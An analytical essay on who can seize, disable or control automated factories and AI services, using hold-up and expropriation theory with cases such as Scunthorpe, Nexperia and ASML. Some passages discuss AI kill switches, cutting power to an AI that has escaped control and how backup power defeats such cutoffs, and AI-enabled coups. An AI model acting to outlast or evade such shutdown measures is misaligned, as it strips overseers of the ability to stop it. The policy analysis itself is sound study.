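# Who can seize or disable automated infrastructure, and who therefore controls it

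## What it means to own, seize or disable an automated system

Automated infrastructure is equipment and services that produce or deliver goods with little human labour. It includes robot-run factories, driverless vehicles, data centres and the AI models that run in them. These systems still need electricity, software, spare parts, permits and often a live connection to the firm that built the machines. Whoever supplies one of these has some control over the system, even without owning any of it.

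Factories of this kind, called "dark" or "lights-out" factories in the trade, already exist in a limited form. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has a plant where robots build robots for up to 30 days at a time without personnel, according to Hannover Messe's *The last one turns off the lights*. Philips makes electric shavers in the Dutch town of Drachten with more than 120 robots and a small team for final checks. At Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing, over 700 robots help produce a vehicle every 76 seconds with few workers in sight, VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* reports. Some of these figures come from the operators and probably make the factories look better than they are. *Lights-out factory*, a page from Siemens, which sells the software, makes more modest claims. It says that full automation is easiest for one standard product on a fixed schedule, and that people still watch from a distance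 and step in when an alert arrives.

### The layers and the parties

An automated system depends on six layers. The site and its power, including the grid connection and any cooling water, are at the bottom. The machines and the chips that control them come next, followed by the network and the cloud accounts, which carry instructions in and data out. Accounts are easy to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product from the software firm MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one AI agent or an entire company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

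The fourth layer is the AI model. An operator that holds the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, can run it on its own chips and keep using it after a dispute with the firm that made it. An operator that instead sends requests to a model hosted by another firm can lose access in a dispute. The fifth layer is updates and spare parts, whose loss may take months to affect the system. The sixth is skilled staff, who may take years to replace.

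The owner holds title to the equipment and the operator runs it day to day, though one firm often does both. The vendor made or services the equipment and keeps some access to it after the sale. The model provider runs the AI model and sells access to it, or licenses copies. The host state is where the equipment stands. Each vendor and model provider also has a home state, whose law binds it, and that state can act through the firm without sending anyone near the plant. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, so the order led to a global shutdown (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

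*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls the party that can operate a kill switch the "intervention owner" and notes that it need not be the technology's developer or owner. In research on national AI capacity, *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a country can overestimate its control if it looks only at where its data is stored, because control also depends on ownership, supply chains and the location of the computers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats operational control as decisive, meaning the ability to observe a system and to make, check and act on decisions about it.

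### Four powers that can lie in different hands

Legal title is ownership that a court will enforce. Seizure means taking possession of a system to run it, with or without title. Disablement means stopping or degrading a system without taking possession of it, and remote disablement means doing so from a distance. Destruction means damaging a system so badly that no one can restart any of it.

Whether disabling a system also destroys it depends on the process. A robot arm that loses power can usually start again, but a blast furnace that runs out of coking coal and iron ore cools and may be damaged beyond repair. The Scunthorpe steelworks in England faced this danger in April 2025, as Morning Star's *British Steel staff and civil servants race to keep Scunthorpe running* (2025) explained, so withholding a delivery there could have caused permanent damage.

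The Scunthorpe steelworks also shows that a government can seize a plant without owning it. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the works. The UK Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, which took effect the same day. Under section 3, if a steel firm disobeys the minister's directions or seems likely to, the minister may do anything the firm could do to keep the assets in use. The minister can enter by force, exercise any function of management, hire and pay staff, and then recover the expenses from the firm. The government ran the plant for fifteen months while Jingye kept its shares, then took ownership in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026).

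In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked an emergency law over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose parent company, Wingtech, is Chinese. The law let him block or reverse company decisions while production continued, according to Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). This gave him a veto but did not place officials in the factories. A court then suspended the chief executive and transferred all but one of the shares to a trustee, according to Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). On paper, the Dutch side now had full control of the company.

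Nexperia's Dutch head office had very little control over its Chinese operations. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that Wingtech told employees in China to follow only local orders and ignore those from the Netherlands. Nexperia later said it had "lost actual control" of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Yet the Dutch company still had title. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that the stakes in Chinese subsidiaries frozen by a Chinese court in 2026 included holdings of 100 percent. The Dutch head office therefore owned plants it couldn't enter, which local managers ran. Each side could also hurt the other, because the European factories made the wafers (the silicon discs that carry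 the chips) and the Chinese plants packaged them.

Russia has occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which the Ukrainian state firm Energoatom owns, since March 2022, but it does not control everything needed to operate the plant, which still draws external power from Ukraine's grid. The plant went onto diesel generators on 25 November 2026 after losing its remaining high-voltage line, and repair crews needed a local ceasefire to reach the fault, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). The power that returned on 5 December came from Ukraine's grid, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid* (2026).

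### When a threat is credible

The ability to stop a system gives leverage in a dispute only if the other side believes it will be used. A threat is credible if its maker can carry it out and would still want to if the target ignored it. Credibility depends on ability, speed, the target's countermoves, what the maker would lose by acting, and willingness.

Being able to seize or disable an automated system means controlling some layer that the system cannot run without. Someone may have that control formally but be unable to use it quickly enough to matter. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. They also point out that backup power can counter a cutoff without any planning, as it kept data centres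 running after they lost grid power in two recent events.

Other counter-moves take longer. On 26 October 2025 Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to its Chinese assembly plant in Dongguan, citing unpaid bills. That December the Chinese unit told customers it had enough Chinese-made wafers for all of 2026. The unit's head gave a less favourable account the next September in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), saying that production on the new wafers had reached only an early trial stage in July and August and that the plant was still recovering. The later account is more believable, since a firm under pressure has good reason to tell its customers and its opponent that the pressure isn't working. By that account, replacing one critical input took about nine months for a plant with a large domestic industry around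 it.

Intervening can harm the party that acts as well as the target. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* reports that after the Dutch intervention, China halted exports of Nexperia chips and Honda cut production at a plant in Canada. The minister suspended his order seven weeks after invoking the law. However, the court's measures stayed in place, and the court upheld them in February 2026, so Wingtech did not get its company back and "hands back control" overstates what happened.

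Willingness is the hardest of the five to judge from outside. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that "the incentives are just not aligned" to use one. An operator that shuts down its system loses money and falls behind competitors. A vendor that cuts off a customer loses the revenue, and its other customers notice. If the customer knows that a cut-off would leave the vendor worse off than doing nothing, it can ignore the threat, however well the switch works.

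### Workers as a check, and what replaces them

For most of industrial history, anyone who seized a plant also had to persuade or force the people who could run it to cooperate. At Scunthorpe, the workers were on the government's side. LBC's *Race to save British Steel from permanent shutdown* (2025) reports that they confronted Jingye executives who were trying to get into the works, and that police came to the site. Workers reportedly feared that the executives meant to shut the furnaces for good. The industry minister told the Commons that the government was not aware of any deliberate sabotage, in an exchange that the MP Julian Lewis published as *DBT* (2025). The government did not have to rely on the workers' goodwill, because the Act legally obliges anyone on the premises to give the minister reasonable assistance, and refusing without a reasonable excuse can bring two years in prison.

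Most of the workers at Zaporizhzhia opposed the new management. According to Energoatom, in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* (2026), 22 of the plant's 159 licensed reactor specialists remain, and training a replacement takes around ten years. Some 2,500 employees refused contracts with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear firm, and Energoatom accuses Russia of detaining and torturing people who refused. Energoatom is a party to the conflict, and the head of the UN's nuclear agency disagrees with it about the danger. He called the plant "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown" in The Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026). Both can be right, because keeping six reactors switched off takes far fewer experts than running them. The loss of the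 reservoir that supplied the cooling water is another obstacle to a restart.

Political writers have made the same point about states. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that advanced AI could remove that constraint. It adds that strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force if a ruler could replace the strikers with AI workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about police and armies, which a government cannot antagonise too much while it depends on the people in them.

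These forecasts concern governments, but the reasoning also applies on the smaller scale of a factory. Someone who seizes a plant with a dozen employees has only a dozen people to persuade or frighten. The seizer instead needs working credentials, access to the model, signed updates and parts, so part of the check that workers used to provide passes to the vendor, the model provider and their home states. They can act in minutes and police at the gate cannot reach them, but they are few, they have revenue to protect, and they have no particular reason to care about the town where the plant stands. If the plant holds its own model weights and a good stock of parts, there may be no check at all for quite a while.

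### A robot factory and who could stop it

Suppose a factory makes metal parts for cars. A firm in the host state owns it, and an operator runs it under contract, using twelve staff. The robots come from a vendor in a second state. The vendor services them over a live connection, signs their software updates and is the only source of some spare parts. A model provider in a third state hosts the AI model that schedules the work and inspects every part, and no part leaves the line until the model has passed it. The host state already has a law in force like the British one.

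| Party | Soonest it could stop the factory | How | Could it restart and run the factory without help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and its staff | An hour | Emergency stop | Only after a stop of their own making |
| Electricity company | An hour, or later if the site has generators | Cuts the supply | No |
| Model provider | An hour | Suspends the account | No |
| Robot vendor | An hour over the live connection; up to a year by withholding parts | Locks the controllers, or stops deliveries | No |
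| Host state | A week | Sends officials with an order | No |
| Provider's home state | A week | Orders the provider to end service | No |
| Owner | A week | Goes to court, or ends the contract if its terms allow | No, unless it hires the staff and keeps the suppliers |
| Vendor's home state | A year | Bars exports of parts and updates | No |

The times are assumptions, and a different contract or a fuller storeroom would change them. The last column depends less on these assumptions. The factory needs every layer at once to run, so losing any one stops it. Many parties can therefore stop it, but almost none can run it alone.

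If the host state seizes the factory, the law gives it the building, the robots and a claim on the help of the twelve staff. But if the model provider suspends the account the same day, inspection ends and the line halts. The state can bargain with the provider, and how much the provider could charge is a question for the theory of hold-up. The state can also switch to another firm's model, which means connecting it to the robots and testing it on real parts. Even then, the vendor's spare parts run out some months later, and judging by Dongguan, finding substitutes could take most of a year.

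The result would be quite different if the operator had licensed a copy of the weights and ran the model on chips inside the building. The provider and its home state would then have no control over the factory within the first hour or week, and would keep only whatever influence future updates gave them. If the vendor's live connection were also gone, the host state could seize the factory in the morning, ship parts the same day, and continue production until something broke that only the vendor could replace.

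## Hold-up theory and the power to withhold access

Hold-up occurs when one party makes an investment it cannot undo and another uses the resulting dependence to demand better terms. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to explain why some firms buy their suppliers when a contract would seem to be enough. The theory applies with little change to the robot factory, whose owner pays for a building and a production line that work best with one firm's AI model. That firm can then raise its price or suspend the owner's account.

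### Investments tied to one partner

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates hold-up with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. The press would earn only $1,000 a day above its running costs if it were moved elsewhere, so once it is installed, the publisher can push the price down close to $2,500 a day before the owner would do better to move it. If another publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, the owner has $2,000 a day at risk instead of $3,000.

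The press owner can also threaten to take the press away from the publisher. Klein and colleagues call that threat credible even though it is illegal, because a newspaper would lose a great deal before a court acted. They observe that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not. An automated production line is more like a newspaper, since its owner loses a day's output for every day it stands still.

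*Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) lists the economist Oliver Williamson's types of tied investment, which can be specific to a site, a piece of equipment, a set of skills, a moment in time, a brand, or one customer's volume of orders. The robot factory's investments are specific in several of these ways. Williamson blamed hold-up on opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein argues that hold-up can happen without guile, when an event occurs that the contract does not cover and reputation is too weak to stop one side from profiting by it. His account fits software vendors better, because a provider can double its price at renewal without deceiving anyone.

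### What the factory's owner gets to keep

A simple bargaining model puts numbers on this. Each side has a fallback, meaning what it would earn if the talks failed. If they agree, each side gets:

its fallback + its share × (value of agreeing − both fallbacks)

Suppose the factory's output is worth 100 with the AI model and 40 without it, and the owner must sink 75 before production starts. Suppose also that the provider earns nothing without a deal and that running the model costs it nothing. An agreement then adds 60. If the two sides split that equally, the owner gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the provider gets 30. The 75 doesn't affect the split because the owner has already spent it and can't recover it with or without a deal.

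An owner who foresees this does not build, because the factory would cost 75 and return only 70 to the owner. The factory would have been worth 25 more than it cost, and nobody gets that 25. The provider also loses, because its strong position would have earned it 30 only if the factory had been built.

If the owner could switch to a second supplier whose model is slightly worse or more expensive, it might be left with 85. An agreement with the original provider would then be worth only 15 more than this fallback. The owner would get half of that gain, for a total of 85 + 7.5 = 92.5, so the investment would go ahead even if the second supplier never supplied anything. Any fallback of 50 or more would let the owner recover its investment. With a fallback of 85, the owner could spend up to 17.5 on connecting and testing the spare model without losing money overall.

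The equal split is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With no second supplier, an owner that could win 59 per cent of the gain would build. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a more general rule in a model where one AI provider negotiates an access fee with each of several competing firms. The fee is the one that maximises:

(firm's profit − its fallback)^(1−φ) × (provider's profit − its fallback)^φ

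Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. When φ is one half and the fee is a lump sum, the rule gives the equal split.

In Tsoy's model, a firm's fallback is its profit when it loses the AI model while its rivals keep theirs. The factory might make 40 if the whole industry lost the model but much less if it alone did, so a threat to cut off one customer can be worth more than a threat to cut off everyone. Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little in its model's safety, because it pays for that work before the fees are settled and does not collect the full benefit. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophes.

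### The rights a vendor keeps

Williamson thought that a firm could reduce hold-up by buying the other party. In *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, Oliver Hart objected that Williamson never explained how this worked or what it cost. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) had offered an answer. Because listing every use of an asset in a contract is expensive, the paper distinguishes the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights over everything else. It defines ownership as the purchase of those residual rights. The buyer gains control that the seller loses, so the buyer has more reason to invest and the seller has less.

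In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) reduced the owner's residual control to the power to exclude other people from the asset. They distinguished this power from the right to the asset's profits, which a contract can transfer without changing who controls the asset.

By that definition, a vendor that sells a robot with a remote lock has not sold all of it. The buyer gets title, the profits and the daily use. The vendor keeps a control right, the power to exclude, which it can use as it likes wherever the contract is silent. The buyer can also lock the factory gate, so each has a veto over the robot's use.

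Hart and Moore argue against giving two parties a veto over the same asset. A group missing either veto holder can't use the asset, so its members have less reason to invest in working with it. They note that this result may fail when the investment goes into physical equipment instead of skills. A robot factory is mostly physical equipment, so their argument doesn't rule out retained switches.

A supplier can have a decent reason to keep the power to withhold access. Klein and colleagues describe Tastee-Freeze, an ice-cream franchisor that made its franchisees buy all the machinery except a patented feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. The other machinery had little resale value without the feeder, so a franchisee that let quality slip stood to lose its investment. The arrangement also put honest franchisees at the franchisor's mercy. According to the paper, their main protection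 was the franchisor's desire to sell more franchises.

Hart and Moore use the example of a yacht to show how an extra veto can discourage investment. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give the chef only 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper, and a two-way split gives the chef 120, so he learns it. The skipper has a veto only when he owns the yacht, because his skills are easy to find elsewhere.

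For more complicated cases they use the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose the owner, the robot vendor and the model provider are each indispensable, so that the factory makes nothing unless all three take part. They can join in six orders. Whoever joins last adds 100 and the other two add nothing. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 33.3. The same method gives the other rows here that include the vendor:

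| Arrangement | Owner | Model provider | Robot vendor | Does the owner sink 75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor has no hold; output is 40 without the model | 70 | 30 | 0 | No |
| Vendor has no hold; second model supplier allows 85 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Yes |
| All three indispensable | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | No |
| Vendor indispensable; output is 40 without the model | 40 | 20 | 40 | No |
| Vendor indispensable; second model supplier allows 85 | 47.5 | 5 | 47.5 | No |

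A second model supplier rescued the investment when the vendor had no hold. In the bottom row, where the vendor is indispensable, a second supplier is not enough, because the vendor collects half of what the model provider gives up. An owner planning a backup therefore has to deal with the vendor's veto as well.

Hart and Moore also found that when every party is indispensable to every asset, ownership makes no difference. A state that took title to such a factory would receive the same 33.3 as the previous owner and depend on the same two suppliers. If the vendor is indispensable because it holds an unlock code, the owner can buy the code before building, but no single purchase ends a dependence on the continuing work of engineers who understand the machine.

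The 100, 40 and 75 are invented figures, not forecasts. A VoxEU article on Hart's work points out that economists have no perfect model of bargaining, so his results rely on rules such as the Shapley value. *Theory of firm scope* (Hart and Holmstrom, 2002) says that the property-rights approach seems to describe owner-managed firms better than large companies, whose chief executives often have no substantial ownership rights before or after a merger. Most model providers and robot vendors are large companies, so the approach may describe them less well.

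A bigger gap for the question of who can switch things off is that Hart and Moore assume bargaining is costless and always ends in agreement, so nobody in their model ever carries out a threat to cut off access. Such a model can show how much a threat is worth and how a better fallback reduces that value. It cannot be used to estimate how often vendors cut customers off, and it does little to explain cut-offs that a government orders for reasons other than money.

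### Access instead of title

In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) attribute power to control over access to a critical resource rather than to ownership. Whoever decides who may use the resource can reward people for building their work around it. They argue that granting access can work better than granting ownership, partly because the power a person gains from access depends more on making the right investment.

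Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, give the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi as an example. Institutional investors tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and key executives and important clients went with him. They had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. The shareholders still owned the agency but had lost a sizeable part of it.

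A factory can tie itself to an AI model in the same way. Every month that engineers spend tuning cameras, schedules and tolerances to one model makes leaving more expensive, even though the contract and legal ownership haven't changed. Grossman and Hart's theory already explains the provider's basic power, since the provider owns the weights and can exclude anyone from them. Rajan and Zingales add an explanation of how that power grows through ordinary use.

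*Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) applies both lines of theory to firms that sell specialised AI products through another company's general-purpose agent. The agent's provider can change which tools the agent picks by default, how it ranks them, or what technical format they must follow. It can do this without reopening the contract, and a firm's income can shrink even if its agreed share of revenue stays the same. These firms depend on the provider for customers, whereas the factory depends on it for an input, but a model provider does much the same thing when it retires a version or tightens its usage limits. The paper argues from theory and examples and does not measure how often providers make such changes.

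### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists have argued about General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body longer than about any other case. In 1919 General Motors (GM) agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 per cent. It also bought 60 per cent of Fisher's shares, and in 1926 it acquired the rest. Klein and colleagues presented this as hold-up. In their account, demand for closed bodies surged, the price formula became too generous, and Fisher refused to put its plants beside GM's. GM eventually found the relationship intolerable and bought the rest of the company.

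*The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* (Langlois 2018) counts at least five papers attacking that account. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase 2000) contains the most damaging evidence. It uses trial records and company papers to show that the body plants Fisher built from 1922 to 1925 stood near GM plants, in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint and elsewhere. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber 2000) found that the firms trusted each other before the merger, contrary to the opportunism described in the standard account. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland 2000) concluded that GM bought Fisher largely because it feared that the Fisher brothers, who ran the firm, were about to leave.

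Klein later accepted that the new plants of 1922 to 1924 were beside GM's. He now argues that Fisher only threatened to refuse, and gave way once GM agreed to pay half of the extra investment. The price formula, which was meant to reward Fisher for its own capital, didn't change, so Fisher's profits rose. Coase sees GM's spending on the plants as ordinary business, because he had learned from American firms in the early 1930s that customers normally pay for equipment dedicated to them. Klein and Coase therefore disagree about whether GM put up money because of Fisher's leverage. GM's former president, Alfred Sloan, testified that Fisher's unwillingness to invest "handicapped us considerably", which fits a quarrel about who should pay. The story of badly placed plants is wrong, and the remaining evidence is thin support for a theory that many textbooks illustrate with this case.

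The case is much better evidence that one party can hold title while another has control, as happened at Nexperia. GM's 60 per cent stake went into a voting trust whose four trustees, two from each side, had to be unanimous. GM named only half of the directors, and the Fisher side filled five of the seven seats on the committee that ran operations. Even full ownership did not ensure that the brothers would stay. In 1934, eight years after the merger, William du Pont called their threat to leave together "almost a hold up", according to *The holdup game* (2020).

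### What restrains a supplier

Coase thought that the need to protect future business usually prevents hold-up. His example was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee maker of car frames. GM was its main customer and much of its equipment was specific to GM's cars, yet the two firms worked together well for decades without merging. The example shows that investing in equipment for one customer need not lead to a takeover, though one example can't show how common such relationships are.

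According to Klein and colleagues, a supplier keeps its word if the future profit it would lose by breaking it is worth more today than the one-off gain. Suppose the model provider agreed on a fee of 15 and could now force the factory to pay 30, a gain of 15. If news of the increase spread and cost the provider 2 a year for ever, that loss would be worth 20 today at 10 per cent interest, and the provider would leave the fee alone. If it expected to quit the business in five years, the same yearly loss would be worth only about 7.6, and raising the fee would be profitable. Reputation is therefore a weaker protection against a start-up short of cash or a vendor dropping a product line.

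A long contract can fix the fee before the owner builds. At a fee of 15, the owner keeps 85, and both the owner and the provider do better than with no factory. But the contract has to hold after the owner has spent the 75, and it can create a new dependence. In Klein's account, the exclusive deal that protected Fisher's investment also stopped GM from going to another body maker, which gave Fisher its leverage in 1922.

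A recent experiment suggests that renegotiable contracts protect investment less well when AI agents bargain than when people do. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a unit for one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. It compared AI agents with human pairs from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. With no contract, 41.5 per cent of the human pairs invested. This rose to 67.2 per cent when the buyer had an option to purchase at $15,000 but could let it lapse and make a lower offer, although in theory such an option gives no protection.

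The agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never invested in either case. When the option ruled out a new offer, they invested every time, compared with 90.9 per cent of the human pairs. When asked separately what they would pay for an adapted unit, the buyer agents offered almost nothing. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not affect investment. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute the human result to a sense that each side is entitled to the agreed price, and the agents showed no sign of that. Each game was played once, so reputation could not influence the agents, and agents that expect to meet again may behave better.

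Quality is also hard to enforce by contract. A cut-off is obvious, but as *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) explains, a client can't tell whether a bad answer from a hosted model is bad luck or the result of the provider quietly using a cheaper model. Paying only for good results doesn't solve this if the client leaves after the first failure, because a provider that expects the client to leave has no reason to pay for the better model. The client's freedom to leave, which protects it against high prices, can therefore lower the quality it gets.

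The remaining remedies improve the owner's fallback directly. Hydari and Muzaffar recommend working with several providers, negotiating notice of changes and help with a transition, and investing most in assets that keep their value with any partner. For the factory, these would include its own inspection images and test records, which it needs to get another model working. Klein and colleagues count standby facilities as a cost of hold-up because firms buy them only to strengthen their bargaining position. That description doesn't fully fit a backup model, which also helps when the main provider has an outage.

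A locally held copy protects the owner most. Businessmen told Coase in 1932 that a customer could buy the specialised equipment inside its supplier's plant, so that the supplier had less to lose if the customer left. With a licensed copy of the model weights, the customer itself holds the critical asset. If a frozen copy kept output at 90, the owner would get 95 in any later bargain. The provider would charge for the licence, and the owner could pay up to 20 and still build. But the owner would agree to that price before sinking the 75, while it could still walk away.

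*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* notes that most organisations can't run the best models themselves. The owner's local model may therefore be much weaker than the best ones, but if the robot vendor has no veto, the owner can still break even with a local model that keeps output at 50.

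## Expropriation theory and when seizure pays

The robot factory's owner also has to worry about the host country, which can raise the factory's taxes, change its permits or take it over. A foreign owner can't count on a court to undo any of this. Thomas and Worrall (1990) point out in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* that international arbitrators cannot extract more compensation than the host country is willing to pay. Economists have therefore asked why governments ever leave foreign property alone.

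### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that a foreign investor loses bargaining power to the host government once it has built, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. At first the firm can still go to another country and has skills that the host lacks, so the host offers it good terms. Once the firm has built, it can't take the plant away. Local firms learn the business, and large profits leaving the country make the original terms look too generous. The government then asks for more, from higher taxes to ownership of the plant.

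Vernon's idea fits mines and oil wells better than factories. Eden and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Stephen Kobrin, who found that manufacturers mostly kept their position, particularly in high technology. Other researchers found the reverse of Vernon's pattern in Mexico's car industry, where the government was strongest when the carmakers wanted to enter and grew weaker as they built ties with local suppliers and customers. Thomas and Worrall still think that Vernon's argument holds for manufacturing unless the forces against it are especially strong. Some of the disagreement may arise because Kobrin measured success by the share of ownership a firm kept, and a firm can keep all its shares while paying much more tax.

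Manufacturers kept their bargaining power largely by bringing in new technology that the host still wanted. In the robot factory, new technology comes from the robot vendor and the model provider. The owner can therefore lose bargaining power in the way Vernon described while its suppliers keep theirs.

### Agreements that no court enforces

Thomas and Worrall, whose paper reached its published form in 1994, treat the relationship as a game repeated every year. The firm decides how much to invest, output depends partly on luck, and the government then decides how much of the output the firm may take home. The government can keep everything, but then the firm never invests again. It honours the agreement only if:

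its payment this year + the value today of its future payments ≥ the whole of this year's output

Thomas and Worrall call such an agreement self-enforcing, because it lasts only while the government gains more by keeping it than by seizing the firm's assets. It also can't have a known end date. If both sides knew which year was the last, the government would seize in that year, so the firm wouldn't invest then. With no future investment to protect, the government would have no reason to hold back the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the firm would never invest.

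In their simplest example, an investment of *I* yields nothing in a bad year and 4√*I* in a good one, with even odds. The best investment is 1, which yields 4 in a good year, or 2 on average, for an average profit of 1. The firm can hand over all of that profit by paying the government 2 in each good year. If the government took the full 4 instead, it would gain 2 now but lose an average of 1 a year for ever. Those lost payments are worth 2 today if the government values next year's income at two-thirds of this year's. A less patient government would seize, so the firm has to invest less than 1 to make seizure less tempting.

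Even with a patient government, a firm that sets the terms starts small. If the government values next year's income at seven-eighths of this year's, the firm first invests about 0.26, then raises its investment after each good year, to 0.43, 0.70 and finally 1. The government receives no payments until the third good year, and this delay gives it a growing reason to wait. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies staged their investments, and lost some efficiency by doing so, so that they would have something new to offer when a government pressed them.

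### The condition for seizure

For a single decision about a single plant, the problem reduces to one condition. Seizure pays if:

s × V − c > T

Seizing a plant pays only if sV exceeds T + c. V is the present value of the plant's future output, after running costs, and s is the share of that value the state can produce without the owner and the vendor. T is the tax the state gives up by taking the plant, and c is the cost of retaliation and lost reputation. If V = 1000, T = 300 and c = 200, seizure pays only if s exceeds (300 + 200) / 1000 = 0.5.

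The condition also explains why the owner's terms can get worse without any seizure. If s is 0.7, seizing would bring the state 700 − 200 = 500. The state can therefore threaten to seize unless the owner pays 200 more in tax, and an owner who believes the threat will probably pay.

The cost c depends on the owner's political backing. *State-Owned MNCs and Host Country Expropriation* (Duanmu 2014) studied investments by Chinese firms between 2003 and 2010 and found that state-owned companies could offset some of the risk of expropriation through their government's influence. The effect varied with political relations between China and the host country and with how much the host's economy depended on China. A private owner from a small country has less of this protection.

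Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, built a model around a quantity close to s. In the model, a government can run a project alone but earns only a fraction of the profit the foreign firm would make. Firms invest only if that fraction is low enough. Opp cites a study that put the productivity gap of national oil companies at up to 50 per cent, with the widest gap in Venezuela, and reports that Bolivia dropped a planned seizure of its gas industry in 2006 because it lacked the expertise. The model also predicts that governments will seize industries with simple technology first.

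A state can be better off if it is less able to run the plant. Suppose the factory costs 600 to build, ignoring suppliers' fees. At s = 0.7, the state would respect the owner's title only if it collected at least 500 in tax. The owner would keep at most 500 and so wouldn't build, leaving the state with nothing to tax. At s = 0.5, a tax of 300 is enough to keep the state from seizing, and the owner keeps 700. Opp finds the same pattern in his model, where the government's income first rises with its ability and then falls as the temptation to seize reduces investment.

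### A lock that makes seizure less valuable

Thomas and Worrall note that companies have long limited s, the share of output a state could maintain after a seizure, by placing parts of a process in different countries or by using technology that outsiders have to run. Remote disablement lowers s more directly. Suppose the state could maintain 70 per cent of output with the robots unlocked, but only 20 per cent, mostly by hand, if the vendor locked them. Seizing the factory would bring 700 − 200 = 500 without the lock and 200 − 200 = 0 with it, compared with 300 in tax if the state left it alone. Even a 40 per cent chance of a permanent lock would wipe out the gain from seizure, because the expected return would fall to 300.

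The best-known example is ASML, the Dutch firm that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. Each machine costs more than €200 million. In a 2024 story carried by the Bangkok Post, Bloomberg cited unnamed people as saying that ASML could shut the machines down remotely, amid concern that China might invade Taiwan. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that uses the machines, can disable them too.

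It's unclear how much the switch adds. Evertiq observed that the machines would stop without their many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion. If so, s was already close to zero even without the switch. The switch would still act faster, and it would work even if the invader caught the technicians before they left.

### Whether the vendor would use it

Once the state has seized the factory, the vendor's threat to lock the robots has failed, and carrying it out earns the vendor nothing. Keeping the robots running raises the state's output from 200 to 700, so the state should be willing to pay for that. If the two split the gain of 500 equally, the vendor collects 250.

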